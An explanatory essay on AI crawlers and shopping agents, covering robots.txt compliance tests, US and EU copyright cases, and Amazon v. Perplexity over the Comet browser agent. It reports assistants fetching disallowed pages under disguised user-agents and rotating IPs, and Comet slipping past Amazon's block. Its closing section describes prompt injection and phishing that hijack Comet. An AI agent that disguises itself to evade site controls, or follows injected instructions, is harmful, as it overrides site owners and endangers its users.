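The developers' argument depends on who started the request, while the publishers' objection is mostly about what they get in return. Neither test separates welcome visits from unwelcome ones very well. TollBit itself points out that an agent that completes a purchase may be worth more to a site than a human visitor. The exemption treats that agent the same as one that summarises an article and never sends a reader, so a robots.txt rule against fetchers has the same uncertain effect on both.

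If a site owner disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, OpenAI will obey the rule for OAI-SearchBot and drop the site from ChatGPT's search answers, but it may still fetch the site's pages whenever a user's question calls for them.

The exemption covers a fast-growing kind of traffic. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It must have started from a very small base, since training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

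### Twelve assistants and their secret addresses

Most compliance tests miss visitors that hide their identity. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a test that could detect them. The testers created two pages for each of twelve assistants on a small live website. The pages had no links pointing to them and addresses that nobody could have guessed. Robots.txt allowed one page in each pair and disallowed the other, and every page contained a unique reference number.

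A tester then pasted each address into the matching assistant's chat and asked for a summary and the reference number. Only that assistant had received the address, so any request for the page had to come from the assistant or a service working for it, whatever user-agent string the request carried.

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi did. Mistral's fetcher identified itself by its real name, but Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a scraping company, and looked like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser on Linux. Grok responded to a single prompt with requests from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, all with the user-agent strings of Mac browsers.

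The method is sound where it matters most, in linking each request to an assistant. The reference numbers add a second check, because an assistant could not have guessed them. Search Engine World slightly overstates this check, since it reports that every fetched page yielded its exact number but also that Perplexity replied that it could not open a page the log showed it had fetched. The verdicts on obedience don't depend on the assistants' replies, because they come from the log.

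The main weakness is that the testers used only one site and one round of prompts, so they could not tell a consistent policy from a single odd result. The write-up is also undated, although these products change every few months. The prompts gave each assistant an exact address. An assistant that picks its own sources to answer a question might behave differently, for example by relying on a search index that already leaves out disallowed pages.

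The table sets these results beside the operators' policies and the earlier tests of ChatGPT.

| Fetcher | Operator's policy in 2026 | Liu and colleagues: whole site disallowed | Cui and colleagues: one directory disallowed | Search Engine World: one page disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | Rules may not apply | Obeyed | Ignored | Obeyed |
| Claude-User | Obeys | Not tested | Not tested | Obeyed |
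| Perplexity-User | Rules may not apply | Not tested | Not tested | Obeyed |
| Gemini's fetcher | Generally ignores | Not tested | Not tested | Ignored |

ChatGPT and Perplexity obeyed robots.txt more fully than their operators promise, so site owners cannot count on the same result next time. Because ChatGPT obeyed the file in the last test, it is less likely that its fetcher checks only for a complete refusal. A change in the software between tests now seems a better explanation for the conflicting results, but with so few requests this is little more than a guess.

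### TollBit's counts

TollBit counts violations in traffic to its customers' sites, a much larger sample than any of these tests used. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier 3.3%. By the fourth quarter it was 30%, as Digiday reported. ChatGPT-User had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 42%.

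TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. The figure therefore combines requests from crawlers whose operators promised to obey robots.txt with requests from fetchers whose operators made no such promise. Some of the increase probably comes from owners who disallowed more pages, as in the shoe shop calculation, and some from the growth of user-triggered fetching. OpenAI also withdrew its promise for ChatGPT-User during the fourth quarter. Publishers who wanted to keep the bots out still receive these requests, but the figures do not show that operators became nine times as likely to break their promises in a year. TollBit's business also benefits if publishers conclude that robots.txt has failed.

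TollBit's next edition covers the first half of 2026. PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified in Europe reached disallowed addresses. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 30%, because the newer figure covers only page fetchers and European sites. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot (the crawler of the search company You.com) each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

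A fetcher can also have no recorded violations because few sites disallow it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher, so it can violate robots.txt on far more sites.

The search for laptop deals and the secret pages test suggest that these counts can also be wrong because programs can hide their identity. TollBit found nearly 40 companies that help AI developers collect pages by changing IP addresses, using false user-agent strings or sending requests through home internet connections. These requests can look like human visits, so the count of AI bots may miss them. Programs that falsely call themselves ChatGPT-User would raise the count.

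Many site owners now block crawlers instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. In September 2026, servers on Cloudflare's network answered 38.1% of crawler requests with an error code in the 400s, the highest share of the year, according to SEOmator. They refused 23.8% of requests with the code 403.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawling to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. According to Chowdhury's summary of the accusation, Perplexity used undeclared user-agent strings and sent requests from changing networks.

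Perplexity rejected this. It argued that its assistant fetches pages to answer users' questions, which is different from crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

The first part of the answer repeats the user-request exemption, which covers only part of the accusation. If a fetcher is really a kind of browser, it may not need to consult robots.txt, but that does not justify hiding its name from a site that has refused it. A developer might reply that sites block declared fetchers which their own customers want to use, so disguise is the only way to serve those customers. This reply implies that the user's wishes should override the site owner's, without giving the owner a chance to object.

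The second part is a factual dispute that outsiders can hardly settle. A request sent under a false name from a rented IP address does not show who was behind it. Cloudflare can see far more traffic than anyone who might check its conclusion, but it sells protection against the behaviour it described. Perplexity knows which requests it sent but has an interest in denying the embarrassing ones. The secret addresses in Search Engine World's test offer a way around this problem. In that test, Perplexity's fetcher used its real name and obeyed the rule, but a single test on one site cannot show what Perplexity's systems were doing in August 2025.

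## 2006 to 2026: copyright law and machine-readable refusals

When a crawler ignores robots.txt, the site's owner may still hold the copyright in the copied pages. Copyright gives its holder the exclusive right to make copies, so anyone else needs permission or a legal exception. The United States and the European Union differ on whether a machine-readable refusal has any legal force.

### Silence as permission in the United States

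In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal trial court in Nevada treated the absence of a machine-readable refusal as permission. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted 51 of his works on his website, and he sued Google for offering users stored copies through "Cached" links. His robots.txt file allowed all crawlers. He knew that a "no-archive" tag would stop Google from offering stored copies of his pages, but he deliberately left it out. The court held that Field had given Google an implied licence, because he knew how Google would use his work and encouraged it by staying silent. The court also accepted other defences, including fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission.

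Because this reasoning depends on what the owner knew, it applies much better to Field, who understood the tag and hoped to sue, than to the many artists who have never heard of robots.txt.

Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, tried to extend the argument in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Its crawler scanned news sites, and the company sent paying subscribers excerpts, including some from Associated Press (AP) stories. Meltwater said it had an implied licence because the sites that published AP's stories could have used robots.txt to keep its crawler out. Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York disagreed. She reasoned that a copier has to show it had permission, and that Meltwater's rule would instead make the owner responsible for preventing the copying. AP had also never dealt with Meltwater in a way that suggested an agreement. Cote rejected Meltwater's fair use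 defence as well, and the companies settled later that year.

After *Meltwater*, a site owner's failure to block a crawler in robots.txt is weak evidence of a licence unless the owner knew about the particular use and seemed to accept it. Neither ruling binds other judges.

### Is robots.txt a digital lock?

Owners who did write a refusal have tried to enforce it under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which Congress wrote to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and software. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) puts the damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Damages at that rate could ruin the operator of a crawler that makes millions of requests.

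Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York sets out the definitions in a ruling on OpenAI's crawler, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a visitor to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling it without that authority. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the work is copyrighted, that the measure controls access to it, that the copyright owner authorised the measure, and that the defendant circumvented it.

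In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt could be such a gate, though only in unusual circumstances. A law firm defending a client against Healthcare Advocates had looked up old versions of the company's website in the Internet Archive. The Archive at the time hid its stored copies of any site whose robots.txt file refused its crawler, and Healthcare Advocates had recently added such a file. The Archive's servers malfunctioned and delivered some of the copies anyway. The court held that robots.txt controlled access in this case because the Archive's system normally enforced it. But it found that the law firm hadn't bypassed the gate, because the gate wasn't working and the firm had used the Archive in the ordinary way.

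The visitor in that case faced a technical barrier that the Archive had built and robots.txt only activated. A crawler that reads a site directly encounters the robots.txt file but no such barrier. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI over this more common situation. According to Courthouse News, Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, became more active on some of its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it.

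Stein dismissed the circumvention claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn (quoted in MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI*, 2025). He said a crawler can reach the pages without doing anything except "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). He added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, so the claim would have failed even if robots.txt had counted as an access control.

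Ziff Davis asked to add allegations that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, and that OpenAI then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein denied the request three days after his first ruling, even assuming that the allegations were true. The file does not control access, because each developer chooses whether to obey it, even if reputable developers do so by default. If the allegations are true, OpenAI broke a promise, but liability under section 1201 depends on how the measure itself works.

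Ziff Davis's claims for contributory infringement and for the removal of copyright information survived. Stein dismissed its unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI because federal copyright law displaces that claim. Sookman (2025) notes that earlier rulings on AI training had reached the same conclusion.

### SearchGuard and the two suits against SerpApi

A site can also put up a barrier that does stop programs. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a JavaScript challenge. According to PPC Land, a person's browser answers the challenge without the person noticing, while a large automated system usually fails. Google says that SerpApi, a company that sends it automated searches and sells the results, disguised its requests as human ones and shared the pass from one solved challenge with browsers that had never solved it.

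Google sued SerpApi under section 1201 in December 2025. SerpApi calculated damages of $7.06 trillion by applying the $200 minimum per act of circumvention to Google's count of SerpApi's requests, which implies about 35 billion acts.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California agreed with Google that faking a human visitor's browser and sharing passes could amount to circumvention, but she dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. Google had said that only some of its results included copyrighted material. Where a page of results has none, SearchGuard protects nothing that the DMCA covers, and Google cannot bring that part of its claim again. The rest of the claim concerned images that Google licenses for the information boxes beside its results. Google had not shown that the owners of those images authorised SearchGuard.

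Google tried again in August, citing its licence from Reddit, two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy as sources of authority. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. Gonzalez Rogers gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again and said the dismissal would otherwise be final.

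Google is also in an awkward position because it built its search engine by copying other people's sites. Meredith Rose of the non-profit Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that the company had talked itself into "a little bit of a corner". According to Novaknown, Google has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, and that argument could be used against its own AI summaries.

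Reddit has had more success than Google in suing over the same barrier. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity of evading protections to collect its users' posts. Reddit says SerpApi took the posts from Google's search results and Perplexity used them to answer questions. On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, a judge in the Southern District of New York allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity to proceed.

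SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that anyone could read. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that the judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for others. The judge also thought that excerpts of several sentences could be creative enough for copyright protection. On the question of authority, Reddit pointed to the rights its users grant it and to its agreement with Google, which requires Google to protect the posts. Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had configured and run the searches.

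It is not entirely clear why the Reddit licence helped Reddit in New York but not Google in California. Reddit may be better placed to show what its users agreed to, and it also owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts it wrote itself. Both judges ruled on allegations, and neither case has reached trial. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a legal commentary, advises companies that license data to write down who may protect it and how.

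A news publisher that puts a bot challenge in front of its articles would avoid most of Google's problems, because it owns the copyright and authorised the barrier itself. The barrier could serve other purposes too, since Search Engine Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers did not require SearchGuard to narrowly target copyrighted material. US law therefore gives owners who want a claim under section 1201 a reason to block crawlers with a technical barrier instead of relying on robots.txt.

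### The European opt-out

EU copyright law itself lets owners refuse some text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data. The 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for such mining. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online content, the owner should reserve the right by an appropriate method "such as machine-readable means", according to extracts of the directive published by W3C, a web standards body.

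The directive does not define "machine-readable". The main case on its meaning concerns a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke that was on a stock photo agency's website. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for AI research, downloaded the picture to check whether it matched its description, then listed the picture's web address in a dataset. The agency's terms prohibited the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose.

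Kneschke lost in Hamburg's regional court in 2024 and again in its higher regional court on 10 December 2025. Both courts applied the research exception, under which the agency's refusal made no difference. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the higher court treated creating and publishing the dataset as research.

The higher court also considered how Article 4 would apply. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the court found that the agency's terms covered LAION's download even though they did not mention text and data mining, but that the terms were not machine-readable. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes the court's test as "machine-actionable", meaning that software has to be able to find the refusal and act on it automatically. The regional court, by contrast,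 had suggested in 2024 that a refusal in ordinary language might be enough if AI could understand it.

LAION downloaded the picture in 2021, and the higher court judged the terms by the technology of that time. A language model can now read such a sentence easily, so the same test might give a different result for a page copied in 2026. But a crawler that visits millions of sites would have to find the right document on each one and interpret it correctly. According to Heise's *AI Training*, the higher court allowed a further appeal. The Federal Court of Justice announced in a May 2026 press release, republished by the picture agency association CEPIC (2026), that it would hear the case.

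In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to images, each paired with a description. In their English-language sample, 60% of the images from the 50 most common domains came from sites whose terms of service prohibited scraping. Under the Hamburg test, a refusal found only in a site's terms of service would probably not count as an opt-out from Article 4.

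Kneschke's case also shows that a work's owner often does not control the website where it appears. The agency wrote the refusal and could edit the site's robots.txt file, but a photographer whose pictures are on many sites usually cannot edit any of those files. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that rightsholders find robots.txt too limited but have not agreed on a replacement.

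### The Code of Practice and the missing list

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and complying with Article 4 opt-outs. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet this and other duties. Its signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt (quoted in W3C, 2025) and to comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols.

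Obeying robots.txt is therefore more than a custom for those companies, but their promise covers crawlers that gather training data and does not clearly extend to user-triggered fetchers. Companies that do not sign still have the duty under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises every provider and has effective enforcement powers from August 2026.

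Providers must also publish a summary of their training data that names their crawlers and lists the top 10% of the domains they scraped. The list may help a large news site find out that a provider scraped it, but is less likely to include a small site.

The Commission has been trying to decide which protocols other than robots.txt the companies must obey. It plans to publish a list of generally agreed opt-outs and, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, to review the list at least every two years. It held a first workshop on 2 June 2026, and in July it said the work was continuing.

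The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which gives the technology industry's view, reports that participants disagreed at the workshop and that the Commission postponed the second one. It argues that none of the seven methods under discussion is ready. One method places a file on the website, which the article says adds nothing to the location-based control that robots.txt already gives. Another attaches the refusal to each image as metadata, which could help photographers like Kneschke, but websites routinely strip metadata when they compress images. The article also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations and left AI developers underrepresented, though SCL says signatories of the Code would receive invitations by default.

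A study for the Commission found existing opt-out methods fragmented and often ineffective, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission is considering a central register that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints, so that a refusal could apply to every copy of a photograph, wherever it appeared. There are similar disputes over who should define the terms in new vocabularies for expressing preferences.

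### The same article in two legal systems

Suppose a news site disallows a company's training crawler in robots.txt, and the crawler copies an article anyway without having to bypass any other barrier.

In the United States, the publisher can sue for copyright infringement, and its refusal makes it very hard for the company to claim an implied licence. But the company can still rely on fair use, which does not require the owner's permission. Lee and colleagues note that US judges ruled that training on copyrighted material was fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, while the companies' alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute. A judge might hold the ignored refusal against the company, but none of the rulings described here makes it decisive. Under Stein's reasoning, the publisher has no circumvention claim.

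In the EU, if robots.txt is a valid opt-out, the refusal removes the copyright exception that a commercial developer would normally rely on. Copying then infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or another exception applies. The publisher could sue in a national court, and the AI Office could examine whether the developer complied with the AI Act.

| What the site does | United States | European Union |
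|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | The copier needs a licence or fair use, and silence rarely proves a licence | Article 4 allows the copying |
| Disallows the crawler in robots.txt | Fair use may still allow the copying, and ignoring the file is not circumvention | Article 4 no longer applies, if the opt-out is valid |
| Refuses only in its terms of service | Fair use may still allow it, with a possible contract claim | Article 4 probably still applies under the Hamburg test |
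| Disallows a non-profit research group | Fair use may still allow it | Article 3 allows the copying anyway |

An owner who stays silent is in some ways worse off in the EU, because Article 4 grants the permission that Meltwater tried to infer from silence, but an owner who refuses in the right format is better off there. An owner who makes a formatting mistake like weather.com's "Disallow: *" could lose the opt-out.

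The European position is also less certain than it appears in the table. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has yet to interpret Article 4, and the Commission listed C-250/25, a case that raises the question, as pending in July 2026. If the company copied the article onto a server in the United States, its lawyers would probably argue that EU copyright law does not apply to the copying. The AI Act's duty is harder to avoid this way, since it applies to any company that places its model on the EU market.

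### Agents that buy and book

An agent that orders shoes or books a room copies very little. It needs prices, sizes and dates, which are facts that copyright does not protect, and it has little reason to keep the page after the order. Its browser makes temporary copies of the pages it opens. Judge Collins relied on such copies against RMG in 2007, but a copyright claim over a single customer's purchase would be much weaker than one over bulk ticket-buying. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2014, in another dispute involving Meltwater, that a person who views a web page does not need permission for the copies on the screen and in the browser's cache.

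The ban on circumvention might give a shop slightly more control. If the shop owns the photographs on its pages and protects them with a bot challenge, it could argue that an agent that gets past the challenge has broken a digital lock, even if the customer only wanted to buy shoes. Companies have tried to use section 1201 against makers of garage door openers and printer ink refills. US appeals courts disagree on whether the section applies when circumvention is unconnected to copyright infringement, and the judge in Reddit's case left that question open.

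The better-known dispute over a shopping agent involved a different law. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's agent concerned whether Perplexity had violated the CFAA and a similar Californian statute by accessing Amazon's computers.

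## 2025 to 2026: Amazon v. Perplexity and agents that use a customer's account

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell the assistant to find and buy a pair of running shoes, and the assistant does this through the customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, but Perplexity did not. The courts then had to consider whether the customer's permission was enough without Amazon's.

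### Amazon's warnings and the lawsuit

The companies had already clashed over an earlier feature, Buy with Pro. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon objected that this broke its Prime membership terms and made returns difficult for customers. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached an agreement on terms.

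Comet used the customer's account instead. Amazon noticed Comet in early August 2025, although Kaba says it presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, and Amazon asked Perplexity to comply. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. In court, the two companies still disputed whether Perplexity knowingly altered the assistant's user-agent string after the block.

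A user-agent string that identified the assistant would have let Amazon block it with a simple rule. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not give access to the company's AI products, so Perplexity could expect to be blocked if it identified the assistant.

In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify the assistant and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the shop, and gave it until the following Monday. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that large corporations were using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people".

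Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November in the Northern District of California, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. In the complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". But Amazon did not sue for trespass. It sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Amazon probably thought it would be easier to bring claims under these anti-hacking statutes than to prove harm to its computers or show that Perplexity itself had accepted its terms.

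IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, compared the complaint with hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn and doubted that either of Amazon's CFAA claims was actionable. The comparison helps Perplexity less than it may seem, because hiQ won its CFAA ruling over public pages, while Comet worked behind a login.

### The injunction of March 2026

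On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a central question was whether the customer's consent was enough or the site's terms controlled, and that Chesney sided with the site. Her result matches *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook could exclude a company that users had allowed into their accounts. She also accepted that the hours Amazon's staff spent detecting and blocking Comet count towards the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

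Chesney had indicated in a tentative ruling that the case was close, but her written order was short. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling it a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. He mainly objects that she ignored what made the case unusual, namely that the software was acting on its users' instructions.

The injunction was in effect only briefly, if at all. Chesney suspended it for seven days, Perplexity appealed the day after the order, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended the injunction pending a decision on the appeal. Perplexity's main argument was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" of Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

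At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Stockopedia reported. He suggested that the customer could be seen as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

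### What happens when Comet shops

Comet runs on the customer's computer, as Chrome does. When the customer asks for running shoes, Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. Comet's assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions. The servers determine the next step and send it back to the assistant, which carries it out in the browser. The browser may then send another request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

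Perplexity's servers therefore receive the contents of Amazon's pages and direct the assistant around the shop, but they do not exchange messages with Amazon's servers. The Ninth Circuit took its clearest description of this from a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed it jointly with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations.

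This detail mattered because the CFAA penalises access, which the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* described as entering a computer system or a part of one. If Perplexity never entered Amazon's computers, it did not need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers are not passive when they direct the assistant inside a customer's account. In Amazon's view, the company that chooses the clicks is the one accessing the account, whichever computer sends them.

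### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Judge Milan Smith began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. He read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. He reasoned that the assistant is a tool, "however advanced", so it cannot itself be the one that accesses Amazon.

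Smith concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and uses the assistant to carry out specific acts there. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but he held that these activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's commentary *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the reasoning as resting on the meaning of the word "whoever". But that only rules out the assistant as the one accessing the site. Crawlers are tools too, and nobody doubts that a company accesses the sites its crawler visits. The harder question is whose tool the assistant is when it clicks "Buy", and Smith answered it in a few sentences, without giving a general test.

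The route that requests take cannot alone determine who accessed Amazon. If a criminal took over a customer's computer and ordered shoes from the customer's Amazon account, every request would still come from that computer, yet it would be strange to conclude that the criminal had not accessed Amazon. Comet's case must differ partly because its customer asked for the purchase. Smith relied on both the customer's request and the use of the customer's computer, but did not explain what should happen when only one is present.

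Smith then had to address *Power Ventures*, which binds later panels of the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that the earlier panel had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. He said the cases differ "in several respects" but explained only this one. Another, more concrete difference is that Power connected to Facebook from its own computers.

Perplexity's preferred precedent also did not fit perfectly. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge declined to find that a browser extension violated the CFAA by recording what Facebook showed its users and sending copies to BrandTotal. The judge reasoned that the extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the users. Smith acknowledged that Comet's assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

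Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, any remaining doubt favoured Perplexity. Under the rule of lenity, courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case. Smith thought liability here would require a novel reading of a law against hacking. He also feared that Amazon's theory could make customers criminals for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it gain unauthorized access.

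This last argument offers customers limited reassurance. Smith treats the customer as the person who accesses Amazon, and so as the one primarily responsible if that access is unauthorized, whereas Amazon's theory would have made the customer Perplexity's accomplice. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose customers to prosecution on these facts, but he did not rule on whether they had authorization.

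The California claim failed for the same reason, although the CDAFA is broader. It covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed without permission, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers work out the assistant's steps, so they arguably cause that input. Smith answered that liability still depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the customer. This seems to be the weakest step in the ruling, since two people can cause the same access.

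### What the ruling left open

Chesney had ruled that the customer's permission was not enough. The Ninth Circuit set aside her injunction without ruling that the customer's permission was enough. In the court's view, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, so it didn't need anyone's permission. Smith expressly declined to decide the remaining elements of a CFAA claim, including what counts as a loss.

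He also confined the ruling to the evidence in the case. He wrote that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law, and he said the ruling did not create a new legal regime for agents.

In a footnote that may prove as important as the main holding, Smith wrote that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon can therefore still prohibit its customers from using agents, and a customer who accepts that term and ignores it may be in breach of contract. The ruling also does not require Amazon to give Comet access, so Amazon can still block the assistant if it can detect it.

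Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon's description of Comet as "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the trial court.

### The case for the customer's choice

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may look at shoes, compare them and buy a pair may also use software to do so. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout, and nobody would accuse Apple of breaking into Amazon for that.

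EFF considers the ruling legally and technically correct because customers, rather than Perplexity, operate the tool. The argument is strongest where a site's objection is unrelated to what the customer is doing. If a shop could make it a federal offence to supply software it disliked, it could decide which browsers and assistants its customers could use, and a new company would need every large shop's approval before it could sell anything.

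Amazon also competes with Perplexity and launched its own agents in 2025. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to hold back rivals and "bombard" customers with advertisements. An assistant that goes straight to the cheapest suitable shoe presumably bypasses those advertisements. Amazon's alleged motive does not determine what the CFAA means, but it is a reason to be careful about giving site owners a veto that prosecutors can enforce.

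The dispute also affects journalism and research. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, and often rely on volunteers who give these tools access to their accounts. A platform would have an interest in stopping an investigation of itself. If it could withdraw the investigators' authorization by letter, the volunteers' consent would not protect the investigators.

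The comparison with Safari is imperfect because Safari fills in the form the customer is looking at and the customer decides what to do next, whereas Comet's assistant sends pictures of the account to another company, which works out the next step. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself describes the assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Comet is easier to defend by arguing that customers may delegate their shopping than by arguing that it is an ordinary browser.

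### The case for the shop's control

Amazon first demanded disclosure. Kaba argued that a shop has to know when an agent is at work so it can monitor the agent, restrict harmful conduct and talk to the developer about problems. Amazon later compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and accept that some will decline to take part.

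That comparison fits Buy with Pro better than Comet. When Perplexity placed orders through its own accounts, it stood between the shop and the customer, as a delivery app does. With Comet, Amazon still has the customer's name, address, payment details and order history, and the only change is that an agent operates the browser.

The security argument is more serious. Kaba cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Other researchers had found that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask its user for banking details. A hijacked assistant inside an Amazon account could cause harm that Amazon might have to remedy, and Amazon cannot easily tell who placed an order if the assistant looks like the customer.

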